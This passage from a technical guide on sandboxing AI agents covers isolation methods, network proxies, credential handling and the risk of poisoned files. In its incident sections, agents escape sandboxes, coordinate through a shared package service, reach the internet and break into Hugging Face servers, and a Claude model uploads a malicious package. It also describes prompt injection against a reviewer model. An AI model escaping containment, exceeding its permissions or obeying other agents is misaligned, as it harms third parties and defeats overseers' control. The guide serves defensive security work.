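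| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Hypervisor, virtual devices, processor | 100 ms | Program may control the guest |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who measured only Sandlock and Docker and give approximate figures for the rest. They suggest that a sandbox with a stronger barrier doesn't have to start more slowly, since much of Docker's delay comes from preparing images and namespaces.

Whether the delay matters depends on how often the harness starts a sandbox. If a coding agent runs 50 commands and the harness creates a new container for each, start-up takes 50 × 0.3 = 15 seconds. Sandlock's start-up time for the same commands would total 0.3 seconds. If all 50 commands share one container, start-up adds only 0.3 seconds.

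### The local sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex

A coding agent on a programmer's own computer needs the programmer's files and tools, which makes process rules attractive. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox of this kind for Claude Code. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and applies to every program that a command starts.

If Ana ran Claude Code under her own account with the default settings, the program could read her payroll file. As of May 2026, those settings let sandboxed commands read nearly the whole computer but write only in the working folder. The program's connection to example.net would go to a *proxy*, a go-between outside the sandbox that checks the server's name against a list of approved ones. Since example.net isn't on the list, Claude Code would ask Ana whether to allow the connection, and the figures would stay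 on her computer if she refused. She could also block reading of her home folder, with an exception for the project.

Limits on network access and file system access are each much weaker without the other. Anthropic explains that a program with unrestricted access to the network could send out private keys, while one with unrestricted access to the file system could change the computer's settings to gain access to the network.

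Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking, and Anthropic found that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many accidents or attacks were prevented, but fewer prompts should still improve safety by reducing approval fatigue.

The sandbox has several deliberate openings. Docker doesn't work inside it, for example, so users have to run Docker commands outside. When the sandbox makes a command fail, the model may rerun it outside the sandbox if the user approves, unless an administrator has turned this option off. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap isn't installed, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unprotected. A company can change this so that the commands fail instead.

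The command sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file editor, the MCP servers that supply extra functions, and *hooks* (commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments) all run directly on the computer. Anthropic therefore considers the command sandbox insufficient for unattended runs and recommends putting all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandboxing program, which it still labels beta.

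OpenAI's Codex has stricter defaults than Claude Code, whose users have to switch the sandbox on. According to OpenAI, Codex applies a sandbox automatically in its default mode. Commands can then write only in the workspace and temporary folders, and they have no network access. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex asks the user before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. The listed defaults restrict reading less than writing and network access, but users can make chosen files unreadable, including ones that hold passwords.

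Codex makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only, even inside the workspace. The `.git` folder can contain scripts that run automatically when someone uses Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code. The other two can hold settings and instructions for agents. Without this protection, a sandboxed program could leave something in these folders that later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's separate sandboxing program protects similar files, but on Linux it lists the files to protect only once, at the start. If the agent then downloads a second project into the workspace, the list doesn't cover that project's files. Anthropic advises users to review whatever the session created.

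Windows has no close equivalent of bubblewrap, and OpenAI built its own sandbox after judging all the existing options unsuitable. Inside a Docker container, Codex may lack the permissions to create its sandbox. OpenAI then suggests configuring the container to provide the isolation and turning off Codex's own sandbox. A program that hijacks the agent can then reach everything in the container, including the credentials Codex uses, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted projects.

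### Virtual machines for office workers and clusters

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two stronger arrangements. In the ordinary chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container with gVisor. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. A programmer can often judge whether a shell command is safe, but most office workers can't, so asking for their approval would do little to protect them. The virtual machine gets access to the folders the user chooses, and the user can make a folder read-only or allow changes but no deletions. Blocking deletions would have saved the `.env.old` file that Claude Code deleted in Qu and colleagues' test, but it would also have prevented the tidying-up that the user wanted.

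At first, Cowork's harness also ran inside the virtual machine. This had a security advantage, because no program outside the virtual machine could grant the model an exception. But the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside, so the model can now help the user fix a startup failure. The company considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

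The isolation also caused an unexpected problem for companies. Their security software can't inspect what happens inside the guest, so it detects a single process instead of the agent's individual actions. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

Organisations that run many agents often use Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines. By default these are ordinary containers that share a kernel with others on the same machine. The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project provides a standard way to create isolated environments, including ones for generated code. Podala Narasimha describes how it might work for a company like the one with the sales assistant:

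1. An administrator writes a template that specifies the image, the limits and the type of isolation. One line selects gVisor or Kata Containers.
2. Kubernetes starts a few sandboxes from the template before anyone needs them.
3. When a manager opens a session, the harness requests a sandbox and receives one that is already running.
4. When the session ends, Kubernetes destroys it.

Starting sandboxes before they are needed avoids most of the start-up delay, though idle ones use memory. In Podala Narasimha's example configuration, the program runs without administrator rights on a read-only system disk. It gets one processor core, one gibibyte of memory and half a gibibyte of temporary storage. It has no Kubernetes token, so generated code can't use the sandbox's identity to send commands to the cluster. The paper doesn't measure how well this configuration works or how much it slows programs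 down.

### One session, then a fresh start

Reusing a sandbox would save time, but anything one session leaves behind would still be there in the next. If Ana's session leaves a copy of the payroll in a temporary folder, a program in the next manager's session can read it. A hostile program could also replace the statistics library with an altered version that gives false forecasts in every later session. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends a separate sandbox for each session.

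Cleaning up a sandbox between sessions is less reliable than destroying it and creating a new one. To clean it up, the harness would need to find every altered file and every program still running, and a program with full control of the sandbox could hide some of them. If the harness destroys the sandbox, it doesn't need to find them. The next session starts from the same image as the first, as long as no session could write to that image.

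Copying the full image for every session would waste storage, so most systems use *copy-on-write*. All sessions read from one shared copy of the image. When a program changes a file, the system stores the new version in a separate layer for that session, and later reads in that session return the new version. Suppose the image takes 2 gigabytes and a typical session changes 30 megabytes. A thousand sessions then need 32 gigabytes, 2 for the image and 30 for the changes, compared with about 2,000 for full copies.

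The same layer makes it possible to undo changes, as YoloFS does, because discarding it returns every file to its earlier state. A *snapshot* saves the state at a chosen moment so that the user can return to it. A snapshot of a virtual machine can include the contents of memory as well as the disk. When a command ends, Sandlock can apply the changed files to the real folder, discard them, or keep them separately for inspection.

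If the user takes a snapshot after a hostile program has altered the statistics library, restoring the snapshot brings the altered library back. The safest time to take one is after installing the software and before the agent reads anything from strangers. Nagashima also advises users who suspect an attack to cancel the credentials they supplied to the virtual machine, because deleting the machine doesn't cancel them.

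Programmers often want to keep the same sandbox between sessions, because a project can take days and depend on software that takes an hour to install. As a compromise, Nagashima's KVM-Agent recommends one or more virtual machines for each project, which the user can replace after exporting the results. A hostile program could then survive from one day to the next, but only within that project. Prasakis's SideKernel creates a new microVM at every start but has a `save` command that carries installed software and settings into later ones. A user who saves after an attack could also preserve the attacker's changes.

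### What isolation costs its users

Most programmers who use coding agents may not isolate them. Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those, 26 (38.2%) were using an isolated environment, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried. A third of the 68 worked in security, so Prasakis expects the true share using isolation to be considerably lower. But seven of the 35 thought their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some who answered "never" probably do run commands under restrictions. The survey was informal and recruited through Prasakis's contacts, so its results are rough at best.

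Of those who had never tried sandboxing, 21 had never considered it and four had looked into it but found it too difficult. Better defaults might therefore increase its use more than better tools would, which supports Codex's decision to turn the sandbox on by default.

The 33 current and former users had more practical complaints. Eight had trouble getting network connections to work, eight had to set up their tools and logins again from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Only four complained of slowness. All of these problems result from separating the guest from the user's computer, which is why a fresh guest lacks the user's files and logins.

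SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Apple computers, tries to remove these annoyances. It shares the current folder with the guest, connects the clipboard, copies in the user's add-ons for Claude, and automatically opens the guest's network ports on the host. Prasakis, who wrote SideKernel, tested it and four other microVM products for 23 such conveniences. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free product from Docker, each had 19, and the others had 12. Prasakis also chose the tests and did the scoring, so the tie with Docker is less informative than the list of what each product lacks.

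Several of these conveniences weaken the barrier. Prasakis acknowledges that an agent can destroy anything in the shared folder and a malicious one could offer a harmful service through an automatically opened port. Some limitations remain in any design. For example, a Linux guest can't test a Mac application, whereas Seatbelt can restrict the Mac's own tools.

KVM-Agent gives the agent a complete Ubuntu Linux desktop in a virtual machine, where it can install anything as administrator. The user keeps control of the host and can choose among several agents, including Claude Code and Codex. But the user also has to supply memory and disk space, maintain a second operating system, and decide which passwords and connections the virtual machine should have. Nagashima's small research team has used the system for four projects and found this work manageable. Nagashima hasn't yet measured how much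 effort it takes to set up the system or recover from a failure, and a team without a technically minded member would probably find it harder.

### How well the barriers hold

No sandbox guarantees that a program can't escape. Capable models often escaped from misconfigured containers in SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests from *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026).

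Virtual machines may also fail to contain an agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relayed the findings of someone who had used a version of GPT-5.6 specialised in computer security to attack a virtual machine. The experimenter expected the model to succeed, but was struck by how often it did. They concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with such skills because it has too much code to attack, including the code for a virtual display.

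Commenters on the post give more detail, though only at second hand. One reports that some of the flaws were in QEMU, the program that simulates hardware for many virtual machines, and quotes a QEMU maintainer who said that one affected feature was needed only for Windows XP and 2003. Another quotes the experimenter's account of a test against Firecracker, in which the agent froze the machine through flaws in the Linux kernel but didn't escape. The experimenter thought it might have escaped with more time. The kernel's developers have since fixed those flaws.

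If those accounts are accurate, security depends heavily on which features the virtual machine includes. An old feature that nobody uses still gives a hostile guest more code to attack, and Firecracker leaves most such features out. Firecracker's apparent success is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment of limited length. A frozen machine is also still a serious problem for anyone else using it.

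KVM-Agent falls between the two. It runs on QEMU with a graphical desktop and a shared clipboard, but omits shared folders, direct access to physical devices and the host's container controls. Nagashima lists flaws in the virtualization software as a remaining risk, and plans to test the system against a fully hostile guest. KVM-Agent should limit the damage from mistakes and ordinary malicious packages, but Schneier's post gives reason to doubt that it would hold against a model actively looking for a way out. This concerns more than just people who test security models, because an attacker who hijacks a coding agent can also use the model's skill at finding flaws.

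Anthropic reports better experience with its own products. As of May 2026, it had found the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor dependable, but a network proxy it had written itself had failed. The company attributes this to the years other people had spent attacking and repairing the widely used components, which the new code had not been through. That is a good reason to prefer established software, but the record predates the experiment Schneier relayed and can't include escapes that nobody noticed. Anthropic has also seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation chained several flaws to reach Hugging Face's systems.

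The most convincing evidence would be a proof that the barrier has no flaws of a given kind. seL4, a very small kernel, has computer-checked proofs like this, and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine has formal assurance for parts of its virtual machine management. Nagashima also points to Agentic-seL4, a project to build a provably secure sandbox for agents. The University of Surrey announced it in October 2026 with partners in Sheffield and Melbourne. Such proofs depend on stated assumptions, including that the processor behaves as specified. They are also much easier to produce for a small kernel than for Linux, so a developer who wants a proven barrier today has less choice of software and hardware.

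## Network access, credentials and files: what a sandbox lets through

Even a flawless kernel would pass on whatever its rules permit. The forecast program needs the sales table as input, and the manager needs the forecast back. The program may also need a statistics library, current exchange rates or a login for the company's planning system. Somebody has to make an opening in the sandbox for each of these, and each opening amounts to an allow-list. A hostile program can do a lot of harm through these openings without breaking any barrier.

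### Rules for outgoing traffic

*Egress* is network traffic that leaves a sandbox. The safest rule permits none, and most questions about a sales table need none. But suppose the manager wants the forecast in euros, so the program has to fetch exchange rates from a site called `rates.example`. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The developer gives the sandbox no route to the outside except through a proxy, the kind of go-between that Claude Code uses.
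2. The program asks the proxy for a connection to `rates.example`.
3. The proxy looks for that name on its list. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses and records the attempt.
4. The proxy looks up the site's numeric address itself, so the program can't give an approved name with a different address.
5. The proxy opens the connection and passes data both ways. If it can read the request, it checks that as well.

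The protection depends most on the first step, blocking all traffic that bypasses the proxy. Programs are usually directed to a proxy by a setting they can ignore, so something outside the sandbox has to do the blocking. It also has to block name lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into an address, because a lookup is itself a message to another machine.

A sandbox can have internet access without its operators realising it. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Claude's prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. The sandbox did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Trying to connect to an outside site from the sandbox before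 the tests would probably have revealed the mistake.

The proxy's list can be more or less exact:

| Kind of rule | Example | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 203.0.113.7, port 443 | Traffic to any other site at the same address |
| Domain | `rates.example` | Any page, upload or account on that site |
| Request | Reading pages under `rates.example/daily` | Whatever the choice of page can convey |

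Wang and Zheng consider address rules necessary but not sufficient, since an approved address can also lead to services that an attacker controls. Their tool, Sandlock, looks up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address for the whole run, so an attacker can't redirect the name later. Sandlock doesn't accept wildcards such as "any site ending in example.com", because it has to look up every destination in advance.

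Request rules are harder to enforce because nearly all websites encrypt their traffic. The proxy can usually identify the site a program contacts, but not the page it requests or the data it sends. To inspect more, the developer makes the sandbox trust certificates issued by the proxy, which can then decrypt, check and re-encrypt each request. Decryption is optional in Sandlock. It gives much finer control, but it also exposes every password and document in the traffic to the proxy, so a flaw in the proxy becomes more serious. Anthropic's own proxy failed while the established sandboxing components held, which is a reason for caution.

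Even a narrow request rule lets some information out. Suppose the proxy permits only the pages of daily rates for 2020 to 2025, one for each of 2,192 days. A program conveys log₂ 2,192 ≈ 11 bits by choosing which page to request, so twelve requests are enough to leak a 128-bit secret key. The risk is far smaller than that of an open upload page. Only someone who can read the site's visitor records could recover the key, which rules out most attackers, and limiting the number of requests would slow the leak.

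Splitting the task may help more than refining the list. Wang and Zheng cite the "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers and a way to communicate with the outside. One sandbox often needs all three. Sandlock lets a developer divide the work into stages with different permissions. For the forecast, the first stage could fetch the exchange rates without access to the sales table, and the second could read the table without a network connection. Data would move only from the first stage to the second, so a hostile program that reads the sales figures could not send them anywhere. Sandlock can also withdraw permissions partway through a run, for example by cutting off the network after a project's packages are installed and before its tests begin. None of this helps when the last step has to send out something derived from private data, such as a forecast the manager wants to share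 with a supplier.

### What strangers can do on an approved site

If a domain on the list belongs to a company that lets the public open accounts, code in the sandbox can send data to any of that company's customers, as well as to the company itself, and can fetch whatever those customers have stored there.

Anthropic overlooked a case of this in its own products. Willison notes that the company's account of its sandboxes describes how data could leave through the address where its own service accepts files. A sandbox running Claude has reason to contact Anthropic, but a rule that allows the whole domain also allows a program to send files to a stranger's account. The proxy could prevent this by removing any login the program supplies and adding the user's own.

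Uploads from a sandbox need the same care as downloads. Developers often let a sandbox reach PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, because so many programs need it, but anyone can publish there. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Automated scanners had it removed after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including one at a security company that installs new packages to check them.

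An approved server can also forward data without its owner's knowledge. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found such a risk in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. A network-filtering flaw could reportedly make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one.

### Credentials that the code can use but not read

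Suppose the forecast program also has to post its result to the company's planning system, which requires a secret key. If the harness puts the key inside the sandbox, a hostile program can read it and send it anywhere the network rules allow. The attacker can then keep using the key after the sandbox is gone.

The proxy can hold the key instead. Willison describes how this works in Deno Sandbox, a hosted service for running code:

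1. The developer gives the real key to the service and names the one site it is for.
2. Inside the sandbox, a meaningless placeholder stands where the program expects to find the key.
3. The program writes the placeholder into its request, as it would the real key.
4. If the request is going to the named site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key.

A program that prints the placeholder or sends it elsewhere doesn't reveal the real key. The hosting company Fly has a similar tool. In November 2026 Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers that combine key replacement with a list of approved sites. In their design the agent runs outside the sandbox and sends in only the code to be run, so its login for the model service can stay outside too.

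In an article that Willison quotes, Anthropic argues that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". This protects the key itself, as long as the approved site never repeats it in a reply, but not what the key gives access to. While the sandbox runs, a hostile program can make any request that the proxy will complete, so it could overwrite or download every forecast in the planning system. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy would then be using its own authority on a target that somebody else has chosen.

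CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions limited which address it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a person, an action, a resource and a condition. For the planning system, this might mean a key that lets one manager's session add a forecast for Europe, expires after an hour and can't delete anything. The planning system has to support such limited keys, and many systems don't. A proxy that reads requests can enforce part of the limit by refusing every request except the kind the task needs.

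### Files that a program outside the sandbox trusts

A coding agent's sandbox normally lets commands write in the project folder, since the agent's job is to change the project. But Ana's editor reads settings from the same folder, and her version-control program may run scripts it finds there. If a sandboxed command changes one of those files, a program outside the sandbox may later act on the change with all of Ana's permissions.

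In July 2026 Pillar Security published a series of reports on flaws of this kind in several coding agents. Miner (2026) explains in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* that the agent never left its sandbox. It wrote a file that it was permitted to write, and a trusted program later ran the contents. A sandbox can therefore enforce all its rules and still fail to protect the computer. Miner advises schools, where the attack could begin with a project that a student downloads.

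The sandbox limits what the generated code can do directly, but that code also changes the machine's state s. When Ana's editor starts, no sandbox limits its effects, which are E(f, a, s) in the notation used for `pytest`, with s now the changed state.

One remedy is to make the risky files read-only, as Codex does with the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. This is a deny-list within the project, so it needs a new entry for every new development tool whose settings files take effect automatically. Ana could also run the editor's extensions and build tools inside the sandbox, so they read the altered files under the same restrictions. Or she could review the changes before they reach the real folder, though a dangerous line in a settings file may look ordinary to her.

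The sales assistant's developer can choose a stricter rule, because the manager needs only a few kinds of output. The harness might accept only plain text and a chart as an image from the sandbox. A spreadsheet would be more convenient, but it can contain formulas, which the manager's spreadsheet program would evaluate outside the sandbox. Even plain text can carry an injected instruction back to the model.

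The same flaw can arise without any files. ChatGPT displays small web pages written by a model inside a restricted frame, so that their code can't reach the user's account. In October 2026, Willison relayed Parameter Labs' discovery that the main page trusted certain messages from the frame. A second rule limited the main page to scripts from a few approved sites, but these included YouTube, and the researchers could get YouTube to return code of their choosing. Together, these weaknesses could expose a user's private data if they opened a link shared by a stranger. OpenAI has fixed the problem and paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison thought was low.

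### The package service in the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Some tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, a package service it ran on its own network. Many security teams would have recommended this setup, which was meant, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, to reduce direct contact with the outside while still letting agents install what they needed.

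OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used the service to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. Agents on unrelated tasks shared the service under the same login, and they could write to it as well as read from it. In May, one agent left a note asking for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, creating a message board without exploiting any software flaw. The service also had internet access so that it could fetch packages, and by late May agents had exploited a flaw in it to send their own requests through that connection.

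In July, agents that were stuck on their tasks searched for the answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. They used logins that other people had accidentally exposed, along with flaws in the site's software, to run code on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories. The agents spent much of their effort on tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board.

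On 1 July, shortly before the attack, an OpenAI engineer gave a talk about protecting the company from overzealous agents. According to the technology site The Stack, he argued for microVMs over containers and gVisor. Stronger isolation would have helped somewhat, since two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. But when one of them then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and it got out only through the package service. That service was part of the boundary, but it was a large, complicated program that its makers had never designed to contain an attacker already inside.

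A package service for untrusted agents should therefore be as limited as the task allows. Agents need to read packages but rarely need to publish them. Agents on separate tasks don't need to see one another's files or share a login, and the part of the service that answers agents can be separate from the part that contacts the internet. If OpenAI had removed write access, the message board would have been much harder to build, though agents might have found another shared place for it.

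OpenAI also missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. After the service collapsed under the agents' traffic on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared login and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. Like any deny-list, blocking known routes one at a time leaves unknown routes open.

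### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI set a stricter aim for its networks. Breaking into one sandbox or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. OpenAI began using its own models to test the barriers continuously. It also required automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

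OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitor already knowing how this incident happened. Earlier alerts had reached people who decided not to stop the run, so the 30-minute rule may matter as much as the better detection.

Despite the changes, there was another lapse on 20 September, when an agent in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured name-lookup service, an opening that is easy to overlook. The agent kept running for 2.5 hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month, it reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its models, when told to attack the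 barriers, had escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks.

On 18 November OpenAI set out its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier models now train without any live internet connection. A Chinese news report on the statement, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), adds that OpenAI separates workloads with virtual machines and cuts the training clusters off from the internet in both the network and the cloud infrastructure. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the real internet, the system alerts the security team and pauses the run automatically.

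OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops a run by halting the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds aren't directly comparable with September's two and a half hours, which include the time it took to notice the problem and decide what to do. Stopping output when the control fails is the right default, whereas Claude Code by default runs commands unprotected when its sandbox can't start.

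According to the November statement, OpenAI now combines isolation with training the models to behave well, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI concedes even several layers of isolation are not guaranteed to contain a more capable model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) likewise says the lesson of July was that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

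### Can sandboxing be enough for capable agents?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this question in late September. In Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, he presents himself mainly as a referee of other people's arguments. A passage that Willison quotes from the essay contains an argument with four premises:

1. Agents in separate sandboxes discovered that they could leave instructions for one another in a package service they shared.
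2. Those instructions changed what the agents that read them did.
3. Personal agents that different people use also share channels, such as email, chat and documents.
4. An instruction that hijacks one agent and has it pass the instruction on could therefore spread between agents, as a computer worm spreads between machines.

If this is right, giving every agent its own perfect sandbox would not stop the spread, because the messages travel through channels the agents need for their work.

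Nobody disputes the first premise, and OpenAI's report supports the second. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent posted a message telling it to go. But other agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

The inference from OpenAI's tests to personal agents is weaker. Most of the activity came from a single research model, and OpenAI traces the unauthorised messages to habits learned in training for teamwork. Agents from different companies may cooperate less. The tests also lacked the protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard harness and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold, though attacking infrastructure isn't the same as following instructions in a stranger's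 email. For the fourth premise, Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-copying injected instructions, and adds that nobody has yet seen this happen in the wild.

The strongest opposing argument is that OpenAI's sandbox was not properly designed, and that a properly designed one is enough because its limits don't depend on the agent's goals. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, an essay from August 2026, says that a sandbox replaces the question of whether to trust the agent with "do I trust this specification?" People can read and test a specification in ways they can't with a model. This reasoning is sound if the software enforcing the specification has no flaw the agent can find. The experiment that Schneier relayed and the escapes in OpenAI's own tests suggest that this condition is hard to meet when models are skilled at attacking software.

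The next premise is that bad design, rather than the models' unusual ability, caused the July incident. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist quoted by Willison, believes that an openly available model from 2025 with suitable software around it could have escaped in this way and broken into most networks. He thinks the story is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, similarly suggests that the escapes may reflect the security philosophy of the leading AI companies. The shared login, the writable service and the ignored alerts all support this reading. But the agents also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so ordinary good practice might only have delayed them.

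The last premise is that the work never required these openings. Jason Keirstead, of the company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had no need for a connected package service. They could have asked a person or a separate agent to put the packages they wanted in a read-only folder. He also questioned why the sandbox had any way out, since high-security tests normally use a data diode, which physically lets data pass in only one direction. His argument is convincing for a test with fixed tasks. This setup would have removed both the message board and the exit, though the agents would have had to wait for some packages, and by November OpenAI had moved much closer to it. Somebody would still have to decide which packages to hand over, and a hostile package could do harm inside the sandbox, but it could not send anything out.

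Keirstead's remedy doesn't work for the agents in Green's third premise. An assistant that sends today's schedule to John has to reach John, and John's assistant may read whatever it sends. A data diode would make the sending assistant useless. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A sandbox with almost no openings can come close to containing an agent that only has to compute something, provided the barrier holds. If the agent has to communicate, the sandbox can limit who receives its messages and how many it sends, but can't check whether the user would want to send them.

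Some of the remaining risk depends on how often a model tries to use an opening it shouldn't. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut this by up to 96%. Even after a 96% reduction, a model that started at a third would still reach outside in about one in 75 cases.

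Checks by a second model have a similar limit. Johann Rehberger, who studies prompt injection, reported an attack in August on Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. He put the attack's success rate at 80%, and in a few runs the reviewer blocked Claude's own attempt to shut down the hostile program. He advised running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.
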